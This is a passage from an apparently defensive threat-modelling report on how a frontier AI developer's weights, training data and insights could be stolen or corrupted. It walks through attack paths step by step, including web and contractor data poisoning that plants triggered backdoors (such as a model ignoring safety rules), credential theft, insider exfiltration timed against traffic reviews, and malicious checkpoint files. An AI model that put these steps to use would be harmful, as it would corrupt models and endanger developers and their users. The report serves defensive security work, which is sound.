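| Supply chain attacks | 3 | 4 | Tampering with code that the developer builds into its own |
| Human intelligence | 5 | 7 | Bribery; extortion; getting a spy hired |

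For the 2024 catalogue, RAND collected suggested attack vectors from the literature and from experts, then looked for evidence that each had worked in a real attack on some digital system. Where it found none, it still included the vector if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to real cases that weren't public. It included several of the AI-specific vectors for the first reason and a few methods that states use for the second.

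There is good evidence that the ordinary vectors work against companies, including companies that sell security. The breach of the password manager company LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, more than two years after a fix had become available. From 2015 to 2018, the creators of the SamSam ransomware exploited flaws that others had identified between 2010 and 2012, and they reportedly earned $5.9 million by 2018. Anyone can buy a $180 USB cable that gives its owner full remote control of the device it is plugged into. None of these attackers was trying to steal AI model weights, so the developer has to judge for itself how far the same vectors would lead towards its object store.

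Brass-Gershovich and colleagues inherited most of their vectors from the earlier catalogue and identified six as specific to insights:

- surveillance from outside the company
- surveillance from inside it
- looking over someone's shoulder at a screen
- drawing information out of people in conversation
- former employees
- poisoned training data that makes a deployed model collect or leak secrets

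The additions follow from how insights differ from weights. Nobody can memorise a terabyte of weights, so overhearing a researcher can at most help a thief get closer to stealing them. But a new training method may fit into a few sentences, in which case a thief could steal it just by overhearing a conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also point out that stolen weights let a thief use one model, while an insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, if the thief has the computing power, data and engineers to apply it.

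The 2026 catalogue can't replace the 2024 one. It has no entry for distillation, which is one of the example developer's five unacceptable losses, or for direct access to large stocks of unknown software flaws, which is mostly a state's method. It also lists only 10 vectors in the four categories of ordinary hacking, down from 15. The developer should start from the 2024 catalogue and add entries from the 2026 one that could also give an attacker access to weights, such as a leak through a coding assistant. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that internal AI tools with broad access to the company's code may show users material they have no permission to see, which could include a password or the location of a checkpoint.

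### How RAND estimated the chances of success

RAND also scored how feasible each vector is for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), producing 190 scores. It drew on interviews with 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff of frontier AI companies. The experts gave initial estimates, commented on RAND's tentative scores and then debated them in workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the vectors. Some answered with ranges or in words, so RAND describes a score as the "center of mass" of expert opinion rather than a calculated average. It overruled experts only when known cases contradicted them, for example when an expert called an attack infeasible for a class that had already carried it out.

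A score stands for a rough probability. In an example from RAND's press release (2024), an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of discovering and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, while the most capable state might have more than an 80% chance. Those figures would fit five equal bands of 20 percentage points, with a score of 3 meaning 40% to 60%.

Each figure depends on several conditions that RAND set for its experts:

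- **Number of attempts:** one operation.
- **Attacker:** the member of the class who is best at this particular attack.
- **Victim:** an average technology company with only widely available security. If the attack is aimed at a specific defence, the victim has that defence.
- **Success:** the attack brings the attacker closer to the weights. Gaining control of a random company laptop with no useful permissions doesn't count.
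- **What has to come together:** the weakness exists, the attacker can exploit it, and the attacker is willing to bear the cost and risk.

For the flaw in the machine-learning software, "less than 20%" therefore means that even the most capable amateur, in a single operation against an average company, would probably fail to find such a flaw and use it to get closer to the weights. The figure is not an estimate of the share of AI companies that have such a flaw.

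Repeated attempts raise the total. If each operation succeeds with probability p, and n operations are independent of each other, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of ten independent operations has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The true figure for one developer would be lower because attempts against the same systems aren't independent. For example, if the flaw they all rely on doesn't exist, all ten fail. But a developer that may face a great many amateurs can't dismiss a vector just because each one will probably fail.

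Multiplying the scores along an attack path would count the earlier steps twice and make the path look less likely than it is, because RAND's experts had already considered whether the attacker could carry out the earlier attacks that a vector requires.

Comparing scores across attacker classes is safer. Eight of the 38 vectors score 1 for OC1, OC2 and OC3 but more than 1 for OC4 or OC5. RAND suggests that many companies may not be thinking about these eight at all, since a company that expects only criminals has no need to. Including states among the attackers therefore adds attacks that a criminal-only analysis could leave out.

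The scores are least reliable for those same states. Experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. They largely agreed about ordinary hacking, but their answers varied widely on physical intrusion, supply chains and human intelligence. They disagreed particularly about large stocks of unknown flaws and signals that leak from hardware. Most agreed that nobody could be confident of the scores for the AI-specific vectors.

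RAND thinks its scores may be too low, because states may have methods that no outside expert knows about, and most of their intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. The scores also date from 2024, and attackers' abilities may have grown since, partly with the help of AI. RAND also assumed that the attacking state is foreign and wants to stay hidden. A developer whose own government uses its powers against companies at home will have a much harder time defending itself.

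The choice of victim has the opposite effect. The example developer already has encryption, approved lists of accounts and limits on outgoing data, so it should be harder to attack than RAND's average company. It can use the scores to judge what each attacker is capable of, but not to estimate its own chance of theft.

A 5 in the 2026 scores isn't equivalent to a 5 in the 2024 scores. Ten of the 20 experts in the 2026 study attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and ten contributed separately. They judged each vector in yes-or-no terms, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues converted the combined answers into a five-point scale. A high score therefore reflects agreement that an attack is feasible more than a high chance that it succeeds.

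Their broad results are still useful. The experts considered several vectors feasible even for amateurs, including exposed passwords, misconfigured systems, social engineering and compromised software from suppliers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute this to defenders' mistakes, which take little skill to exploit. Tampering with hardware in the supply chain is much harder for OC1 and OC2 because it requires physical access or contacts in manufacturing. Workshop participants consistently ranked human intelligence as the most serious category.

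### ATLAS and the attacks outside RAND's catalogues

The 38 vectors cover two of the example developer's five losses, theft and distillation. RAND left out poisoning. It also left out prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model reads), unless the injection makes a system run the attacker's code. Many of the 38 would also help an attacker who wants to delete checkpoints or read customers' conversations, since an administrator's stolen password can be used for those too. But RAND's scores don't apply to these other goals, because its experts estimated whether an attacker would get closer to the weights and would take the risk in order to steal them, and a saboteur weighs different risks.

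To cover corruption, the developer can use ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, including poisoning and prompt injection. ATLAS is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. Both sort attacks by tactic (what the attacker wants to achieve at a given stage) and technique (how the attacker tries to achieve it). ATLAS also describes cases, some of them real incidents and others exercises by researchers. An exercise shows that a technique can work under the conditions the researchers set up, but it is weaker evidence that a criminal would use it.

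RAND consulted ATLAS and ATT&CK but chose not to use their structure, because it wanted to focus on weight theft and spare readers outside the security industry the extra terminology. An engineer may prefer that structure, since its tactics help put the steps of an attack in order. Unlike RAND, ATLAS doesn't rate each technique for five classes of attacker, so the developer must judge for itself who could poison its data.

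None of the three catalogues is presented as complete, and the example developer's engineers know of weaknesses, such as the partner's administration tools, that no general catalogue could contain.

### Saying which attackers the defences are for

A company's promise of strong security is vague until the company specifies the attacker. In 2024 RAND observed that AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had begun to publish voluntary policies that match safeguards to the risk a model poses. These policies often defined their levels by the attackers the company should secure the model against, but they did not yet contain concrete plans for the security measures.

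RAND feared that, without a common scale, companies would form very different ideas of what robust security against an attacker requires. Suppose two developers promise to protect their weights against "sophisticated attackers". If one means a criminal gang with $1 million and the other means an intelligence agency with ten times as many people, an outsider can't tell the promises apart. The five classes make such promises comparable, provided each developer also states whether it includes insiders recruited by a state and whether it covers sabotage. A company can also set different limits for different assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights against OC4 but its algorithmic insights only against OC2.

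A company has reason to plan against OC5 from the start, because some defences, such as special buildings and hardware, take years to prepare. If it waits until a state wants its model, it will be too late. However, RAND concluded in 2024 that protection against OC5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. The task force behind the SL5 Standard aims to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. A developer that lists OC5 as covered today is therefore claiming a level of protection that specialists are still trying to develop.

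The example developer's managers choose the following scope:

- **Outsiders:** OC1 to OC4.
- **Insiders:** employees acting alone, and employees recruited by an OC4 attacker.
- **Suppliers:** data vendors, makers of software and hardware, and the partner cloud's administrators.
- **Customers:** any paying user, including one with many linked accounts.
- **Aims:** theft and sabotage.
- **Excluded:** OC5. The threat model records the assumption that no leading state gives the company's model top priority.

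Investors and regulators can see from the last line what the defences aren't designed to stop, but the line doesn't make an OC5 attack less likely. The managers agree to reconsider it if the model comes close to automating AI research. They also record that the analysis doesn't cover the theft of training methods by people who never access the weights. That loss was not on their list, and they noticed the omission only when they read the 2026 catalogue.

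The engineers now compile the candidate attacks, starting with RAND's 38 vectors. They add entries from the 2026 catalogue that could give an attacker access to the weights, poisoning and prompt injection from ATLAS, and the weaknesses they know of in their own systems. They keep every candidate, even the military takeover, until the elimination step. For each candidate, they record the attacker's starting position, the asset, the aim, the weakest class of attacker that could carry it out, and whether the evidence is a real attack, a researchers' exercise or expert opinion.

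Some entries describe the same attack. For example, tricking a researcher into revealing a password appears under social engineering in both RAND catalogues and as phishing in ATLAS. The engineers enter this attack once, with all the catalogue names beside it, so that it doesn't take up several places in the ranking.

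## Attack paths to training data and training code

The example developer's engineers took the general technique of poisoning from ATLAS. They turn it into attack paths by following the data from its four sources, through the filtering software, to the training job.

| Point | Who can read the data | Who can change it | What a change could do | Evidence it would leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web crawl | Anyone | Anyone who runs a website, buys an expired web address or edits a wiki | Teach the model a hidden behaviour or a false claim | The crawler's stored copy, with its address and date |
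| Licensed source | The vendor's staff | The vendor's staff, or an intruder in the vendor's systems | The same, in text that the developer trusts more | A checksum mismatch if someone changed the file in transit; nothing if they changed it earlier |
| Contractor | Contractors see their own tasks; the supplier's staff see all of them | The same people | Teach the model to obey certain harmful requests | Entries under one account; disagreement with other contractors |
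| User log | The user; the developer's data team | Users, through what they write and how they rate answers | Shift the model's answers on a subject | The accounts' histories |
| Filter | The data team | Engineers who can edit its code | Let poisoned text through, or remove a subject | The code's history; a jump in the number of discarded documents |
| Training job | Training engineers, and every software package the job loads | The same | Alter the data, the training settings or the weights | The code's history for the developer's own code; often only a version number for outside packages |

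A poisoned web page or contractor's answer enters the training data by the normal route, so the attacker does not need to break into any system and triggers no alarm. Editing the data filter requires an account, so investigators can start with the account holder. The author of a web page can also restore the original text after the crawl, and the developer's stored copy may then be the only evidence left.

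Guo and Tomlinson want data-centre operators to keep chain-of-custody records for data, from its arrival to its influence on the weights. Operators can use logs to trace a document to the batch in which the model processed it. Tracing the document's influence on the weights is much harder, because every batch adjusts the same weights.

### Buying a place in a dataset

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) checked whether an attacker could realistically get poisoned data into a training dataset, as most earlier research on poisoning had assumed. They examined ten public datasets, most of which paired images with captions. The publishers of such datasets distribute a list of web addresses, and users download the images themselves. If the owner of a listed domain lets it expire, anyone can buy it and put different images at the same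 addresses.

Carlini and colleagues found that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, so on the day it was released, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could buy for less than $1,000. To see whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six domains from each and recorded the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, though they served only error messages.

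"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" describes a test in which researchers replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image-recognition model on it. The model gave a chosen image the wrong label the researchers had picked in 60% of cases. With a different set of 1,000 images, they could get a safety filter to classify a chosen image as unsafe more than 90% of the time. They also looked for signs that someone had already used the method against two of the datasets, and found none.

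A second method works on Wikipedia. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on snapshots that Wikipedia makes twice a month, and a snapshot keeps whatever is on each page when it is copied. Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker can predict to the minute when the snapshot will reach a given article, and edit the article just before then.

These results show that placing poison is cheap, but they provide little evidence about its effect on a frontier language model, because the training experiment used images and captions. The expired-address method also depends on a gap between the publisher's visit and the user's download. The example developer avoids this gap if it crawls pages itself, then filters and trains on the same stored copy, but not if it reuses an old list of addresses. The Wikipedia method would work against any developer that trains on the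 snapshots without checking recent edits.

### How much poison a language model needs

Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities studied the effect of data poisoning on language models directly (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Their trigger made the model produce gibberish. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens.

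The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, on about 20 tokens per weight, and inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in the training data. For the two smallest sizes, they also tried half and double the amount of data. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The researchers counted it as a success if perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, rose by more than 50 after the trigger. By the end of training, the rise exceeded 200. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest.

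Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean ones rose from 1,000 to 100,000. The same was true of GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. Without the trigger, the poisoned Llama models behaved normally, so an ordinary evaluation could easily miss the backdoor.

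There are several reasons not to carry the figure of 250 straight over to the example developer:

- **Size.** The developer's model has about 77 times as many weights as the largest one in the experiment.
- **Behaviour.** Gibberish may be easier to teach than, say, writing insecure code for one particular customer. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more documents.
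- **Later training.** They did not test whether a backdoor from pre-training survives realistic fine-tuning and safety training, and earlier studies are inconclusive. In a separate experiment, in which the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.
- **Filtering.** The researchers put the poisoned documents directly into the training data. A real attacker has to get them past the filter, and strings of random tokens are the sort of text that a filter should discard.

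### A fixed number or a fixed share

Earlier work on pre-training assumed that the attacker controls a share of the data, for example 0.1%. Let T be the number of tokens in the training set, L the average length of a poisoned document and s the share the attacker needs. The two assumptions then give different requirements:

- fixed share: documents needed = s × T / L
- fixed number: documents needed = k, whatever the size of T

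Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If the example developer also trains on 20 tokens per weight, its training set has 20 trillion tokens.

| Assumption | 13 billion weights, 260 billion tokens | Example developer, 20 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker needs 0.1% of the tokens | 155,000 documents | 12 million documents |
| The attacker needs 250 documents | 250 documents | 250 documents |

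A larger training set protects the developer if the attacker needs a fixed share of it, because an amateur would struggle to publish enough pages. It gives no protection if the attacker needs only a fixed number of documents, and may even help the attacker, since a developer that needs more text has to accept more sources. The 250 in the last column is an extrapolation, but even if the true number were a hundred times higher, the attacker would need 25,000 documents, still far fewer than 12 million.

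Some attackers could meet even the larger requirement. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a public training set for language models.

The assumed number of poisoned documents also affects whether inspection is likely to find any. Suppose the developer's training set contains 20 billion documents and staff read a random sample of 10,000. If 12 million documents were poisoned, they would expect to find six. If 250 were poisoned, the chance of finding even one would be about 1 in 8,000. The developer already traces a random sample of documents to check that each has a recorded source. That test can show whether the records are complete, but it would almost certainly miss 250 poisoned documents.

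Filtering also helps less. If the filter discards 90% of an attacker's documents, the attacker has to publish about 2,500 to get 250 through. One person could still do this with a program that varies the text enough to avoid deduplication.

### A poisoned software package

An attacker can also reach the data through the software that handles it. LiteLLM is an open-source library that lets a program call AI models from many companies. Developers download it from PyPI, the public store for packages in the programming language Python. On 24 March 2026, an attacker uploaded two versions of LiteLLM that stole passwords and keys. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, and LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) give the likely sequence:

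1. An attacker compromised Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used to check its own code.
2. LiteLLM's build system, which tests and publishes new versions, installed the compromised scanner because nobody had pinned Trivy, that is, fixed it to a known version.
3. The scanner ran in the same environment as the publishing step and could read the long-lived keys for PyPI.
4. The attacker used these keys to upload the malicious versions.
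5. On machines that installed them, the code collected cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets and sent them to a web address that imitated LiteLLM's own.

The attacker never changed the source code on GitHub, so customers who reviewed it would have found nothing wrong. Customers who used LiteLLM's official container were safe because its dependencies were pinned.

Accounts of the scale differ. LiteLLM puts the exposure at about 40 minutes. Willison (2026) links to a count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives over 119,000 downloads in 2 hours and 32 minutes. A developer searching its own logs should use the longer period. PyPI also estimates that 40% to 50% of all LiteLLM installations fetched the latest version automatically. Many users did not choose LiteLLM themselves but got it through one of the 2,337 other packages that depended on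 it. According to the count that Willison links to, 88% of those packages had no version limit that would have excluded the malicious release. The security company CloudSEK estimated that the attack affected 2,500 organisations, but SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) reports CloudSEK's warning that this figure is a reconstruction and needs independent verification.

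After the attack, LiteLLM separated the stages of its build system and began to replace its long-lived keys. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that an attacker got in another way in October 2026, using a key that the company had accidentally published in May. The company had removed the file but never cancelled the key. The attacker uploaded a new malicious version, which users downloaded about 49,000 times in roughly two hours. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon logins to see which AI models they gave access to.

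Suppose the example developer's data team uses LiteLLM to have several models grade the contractors' answers. A malicious version of LiteLLM could steal the key that the grading program uses to open the object store. The thief could then copy the fine-tuning data or, if the key also allows writing, poison it. The LiteLLM notice describes only the theft of secrets, so the engineers added the poisoning step themselves. They don't need a new candidate for the package itself, because RAND's catalogue already includes tampered software.

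### Theft of training data

The March LiteLLM attack reached Mercor, a company valued at $10 billion that recruits experts to produce training data for AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Biometric Update's *AI company’s breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier* reports that Mercor confirmed a breach and called itself "one of thousands" of companies hit by the attack. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data and published samples, but Mercor did not confirm the amount or that the data was genuine. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) states the four-terabyte figure as fact, though its breakdown of the data comes from court filings and the hackers' claims.

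Meta paused its work with Mercor. OpenAI said that no user data had leaked and that it was investigating whether the breach had exposed its proprietary training data, according to DigitalToday. The Next Web reports that a thief might learn how Mercor's clients select data, what instructions they give data labellers, and how they train their models. The reports describe stolen data and give no evidence that anyone altered training material, so the case is stronger evidence for the risk of theft through a supplier than for the risk of poisoning.

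The developer has to look for evidence of theft in access logs and outgoing traffic, and for evidence of poisoning in the data itself. It usually cannot see a supplier's logs and traffic, so it may learn of a theft at the supplier only when the supplier or the thief announces it.

The value of training data has little to do with its size. At about four bytes per token, the example developer's 20 trillion tokens take up 80 terabytes, which an attacker would need 1,600 days to copy out under a cap of 50 gigabytes a day. Much of that text is public. But 100,000 expert answers of 1,000 tokens each take up 400 megabytes, less than 1% of one day's allowance. A cap that slows the theft of weights therefore does almost nothing to protect the most valuable training data, which needs tight limits on who can read it.

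### D1 and D2

The engineers add two poisoning attacks to their list of candidates. Both are meant to corrupt the model, and neither requires access to a finished checkpoint.

**D1: poisoned web pages enter the crawl.** The attacker is an outsider.

1. The attacker chooses a trigger and a behaviour, such as ignoring safety rules.
2. They set up websites, buy expired addresses or time their edits to a wiki.
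3. They publish several hundred or several thousand different documents that contain the trigger and demonstrate the behaviour.
4. The crawler copies the documents, and enough of them pass the filter.
5. The model learns the behaviour in pre-training and keeps it through fine-tuning.
6. Someone enters the trigger after release.

D1 needs all of these conditions:

- The crawler visits the attacker's pages while the poison is there.
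- The documents look useful and differ enough from each other to pass the filter.
- A number of documents that the attacker can afford is enough for a model with one trillion weights.
- Later training doesn't remove the behaviour.
- The attacker can get the trigger into the model's input, which any paying user can do.

The engineers list OC1 as the weakest class of attacker able to carry out the attack, because an amateur can afford the web addresses. They record that the evidence comes from researchers' exercises, in which nobody had to meet all five conditions at once.

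**D2: a contractor alters fine-tuning data.** The attacker starts as a supplier.

1. The attacker gets hired by the company that supplies the answers, bribes a contractor or steals a contractor's password.
2. They receive tasks for the developer's model.
3. They write examples in which the trigger leads to the harmful behaviour.
4. The examples pass review, and the developer adds them to the fine-tuning data.
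5. The model learns the behaviour, and someone enters the trigger after release.

D2 has different conditions:

- The contractor can write the questions as well as the answers. Someone who only answers fixed questions can't add a trigger to them.
- Reviewers don't notice the harmful answers, or see too few of them to suspect a pattern.
- One person can supply enough examples. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier attack on T5, an older language model, that needed as few as 100. A contractor who writes ten a day would need ten working days.
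- Later fine-tuning doesn't remove the behaviour.
- An attacker who wants to harm this developer in particular can tell which tasks belong to it.

D2 avoids the web filter and leaves less training in which the behaviour could fade. However, Souly and colleagues point out that there is less research on the practicalities of infiltrating contractors than on those of poisoning the web. The engineers therefore record that their evidence for the effect on the model comes from exercises, while their assessment of the infiltration rests only on their own judgement.

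The last condition can be hard to meet. Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI to Do Human Jobs* reports that Mercor did not tell its contractors whose AI they were training. But an attacker who had stolen the supplier's project records could find the client's name there.

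## Attack paths to stored weights and checkpoints

D1 and D2 corrupt a model without accessing any file that contains it, but a thief needs a complete copy, and any complete copy will do. The example developer has already decided to keep a register of its copies, so its engineers start by filling in that register.

### An inventory of copies

RAND distinguishes five environments in which a developer must protect a model: training, research, internal use, the public API, and the premises of other organisations that run the model themselves. The engineers search all five, as well as backups, which don't fit into any of them. The sizes are for a model assumed to have one trillion weights.

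| Copy | Size of one copy | What has to read it | Who else often can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic training checkpoints | 14 TB | The training job, when it restarts | Researchers who study the run |
| Release candidates | 2 TB | Fine-tuning and evaluation jobs | Researchers who compare them with their own experiments |
| Compressed copies | 1 TB at 8 bits, 0.5 TB at 4 bits | The servers that answer customers | Engineers who measure speed and quality |
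| Evaluation copies | 1 to 2 TB | The program that asks the test questions | Outside testers, if the developer gives them files |
| Backups | 14 TB | The recovery program, after a failure | Storage administrators; anyone who transports or keeps tapes |
| Working copies on servers' disks and in chips' memory | 0.5 to 2 TB | The program that runs the model | Anyone who controls the server |
| Copy at the partner cloud | 1 TB, encrypted | The rented servers, after decryption | The partner's administrators |

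A training checkpoint takes 14 TB, or 14 bytes per weight, if the code saves the 16-bit weights alongside the 12 TB of 32-bit numbers. A thief who only wants to run the model needs just the 2 TB of 16-bit weights, so the checkpoint's size doesn't protect it. A checkpoint from late in pre-training hasn't been fine-tuned, but fine-tuning takes far less compute than pre-training, and a thief who wants a model without safety training may prefer such a checkpoint.

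Some copies exist without anyone having decided to make them. Guo and Tomlinson describe storage in AI data centres as several layers, including local disks, and mention that the accelerators' fast memory also holds model parameters. Other copies are left over from earlier work, as when an engineer converts a release candidate to 4 bits to test its speed, then forgets the file in a project folder. That copy is the smallest in the company and probably the worst guarded. The engineers also enter the decryption keys in the register, because anyone with the key and the partner's encrypted copy can recover the weights.

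### Who needs to read the weights

A server that answers customers only has to load the weights file, run calculations and return text. No person has to open the file, and the program that opens it can stay the same for weeks. The developer can therefore give read access only to that program.

Researchers write new code for each experiment, whether they are fine-tuning a checkpoint on new data, measuring what happens inside a particular layer, merging two checkpoints or trying a new way of compressing them. Code that can read every weight can also copy them all to another file. RAND argues that most uses don't need such free access. For SL3, its level of protection against OC3 attackers, it recommends interfaces that make copying hard. For fine-tuning, a researcher would submit data and settings, and the interface would run the job and return the name of the new checkpoint.

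A restricted interface works for routine tasks, but an unforeseen experiment needs either an extension of the interface or an exception, and a research group will constantly ask for both. Researchers may also have a legitimate reason to export terabytes of data, such as a layer's internal values for millions of inputs, and stolen weights would be hard to spot among them.

Another reason the training job needs unrestricted access is that hardware fails often, so the job has to be able to reload a checkpoint at any hour without waiting for a second person's approval. The developer's rule that nobody reads a complete checkpoint alone therefore needs an exemption for the job's account, and an attacker who controls that account gets the exemption too. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that a checkpoint is both the means of recovering a long run and a portable copy of the model,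 and it finds that common standards don't adequately cover who may read or change it.

### What a limit on outgoing data buys

The time t, in seconds, to send a file of S bytes over a connection of r bits per second is:

t = 8 × S / r

| What the thief sends | Size | At 100 Mbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s | At 50 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full training checkpoint | 14 TB | 13 days | 3.5 years | 280 days |
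| Weights at 16 bits | 2 TB | 44 hours | 185 days | 40 days |
| Weights at 8 bits | 1 TB | 22 hours | 93 days | 20 days |
| Weights at 4 bits | 0.5 TB | 11 hours | 46 days | 10 days |

RAND assumes that the size of frontier models makes theft easier to monitor or prevent. How much easier depends on what defenders do while the weights are being transferred. Suppose staff review outgoing traffic once a week, and each review has an independent 10% chance of catching a theft in progress. At 100 Mbit/s, the thief sends the 8-bit weights in 22 hours, probably before any review. At 1 Mbit/s, the transfer spans 13 reviews, and the chance of catching it is 1 − 0.9¹³, or about 75%. If nobody reviews the traffic, the bandwidth limit only delays the loss by three months.

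Thieves can shorten the delay by taking a 4-bit copy. At 1 Mbit/s, the theft then lasts through only six reviews, which lowers the chance of catching it to 47%. A thief who already has the weights from before the last round of fine-tuning may need only the changes. An adapter with one billion weights takes 2 GB at 16 bits, which is 4% of the 50 GB daily cap.

A limit on each account or connection also fails if a thief controls several. Twenty accounts, each allowed to send 50 GB a day, can together move 1 TB a day. The limit has to apply to the total leaving the zone by all routes, some of which are designed to carry large volumes. The connection that delivers new weights to the partner cloud, for example, carries complete copies. Customers' answers leave through the serving infrastructure, and copying a model by that route is a separate problem. A network limit does not stop someone from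 carrying a drive out of the building.

For SL4, RAND recommends enforcing the limit in hardware. An intruder who gains access to the account that controls a software limit can change it.

Theft is easier to detect where data leaves the data centre than inside it. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, training clusters move extremely large volumes of data between their machines, and ordinary monitoring may not be able to handle this traffic. When a job writes 14 TB at a time, an extra terabyte moving between two servers hardly stands out.

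### Stolen credentials and flawed software

**C1** is the theft of a researcher's credential. The engineers write it down as a sequence:

1. The attacker lures a researcher to a fake login page or installs malware on the researcher's laptop.
2. They take over a session in which the researcher has already passed the second login check, so they need neither the password nor the check.
3. They search the object store for the smallest late copy of the model that this account can read.
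4. They start a research job that reads the copy and, if necessary, converts it to 4 bits.
5. They send the result out in pieces.

Up to the fourth step, the attacker's activity in the logs looks like a researcher's normal work. An unfamiliar device or unusual working hours may reveal the attacker, and the converted file won't be in the register. Requiring a second person's approval would interrupt the fourth step, but only if that person asks what the job is for. With 40 researchers submitting jobs, approvers could easily stop asking.

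An attacker can also avoid researchers' accounts altogether. They might exploit a flaw in the object store that bypasses its permission checks, and if the store is compromised, its logs can't be trusted either. Or they might break into the management network, take over the servers' management processors, and wait to read the weights from a server when a job loads them. The store's access controls don't prevent this second attack, because the server is authorized to read the file.

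The Foundation for American Innovation warns that a compromise of these management systems can spread across a whole cluster, and recommends treating them as "Tier 0", the most privileged part of the network. RAND's catalogue already lists such software flaws, so the engineers add these details to the existing entries instead of creating a new candidate.

### An insider who already has permission

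In **C2**, an insider copies the weights. One of the 40 researchers reads a checkpoint during normal work, makes a compressed copy, leaves it in a project folder for a few weeks and then takes it out over the network or on a drive. The researcher knows which transfers attract attention.

The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, shows how such a theft can proceed. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the trade secrets to his own computer. The trade secrets concerned Google's custom AI chips, its systems of graphics processors, the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer, and a network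 card. The Justice Department doesn't mention model weights.

Ding was negotiating with one Chinese company and founding another during this period. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports the prosecutors' allegation that an intern used Ding's badge several times while Ding was in China, so that he would appear to be in the office. Badge records alone may therefore be unreliable evidence of where an employee is.

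In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The judge set aside the espionage convictions in August because the evidence did not show that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft convictions stand, and Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026).

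The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage charges, according to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The case is good evidence that a trusted engineer can copy secrets over a company network for about a year, but weaker evidence about weights, which are much larger. Even at a generous 1 MB per page, 2,000 pages come to 2 GB, which is 1/500 the size of the example developer's 8-bit weights. A cap of 50 GB a day would have let all of it through on the first day, and an alarm for unfamiliar destinations might have missed uploads to Google's own cloud service. A year is still long enough to steal weights, because a thief who sends 1 Mbit/s unnoticed for that long can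 copy nearly 4 TB.

Ding's lawyers argued that a wide range of Google's employees and contractors could see many of the documents, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales de tecnología* (2026). The jury rejected the defence, but wide access does make theft harder to investigate. If 40 people read checkpoints every week, an investigator can learn very little from one more read.

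### Checkpoint files that run code

**C3** is malicious code that runs when someone loads the model file containing it. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports a warning from F5 Labs researchers that Pickle, a format often used to distribute models, allows this, and that attackers have hidden malicious programs in model files. F5 Labs adds that a scan by the website hosting a model does not guarantee that the model is safe.

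An attacker hides code in a model or adapter that researchers are likely to try, then publishes it. A researcher at the developer downloads it and loads it in the research cluster to compare it with the company's own model. The hidden code runs with the permissions of the researcher's job, so it can read every checkpoint the job can read, search for keys and, if the job has write access, alter or delete files. A firewall that blocks intruders doesn't prevent this, because the researcher downloaded the code.

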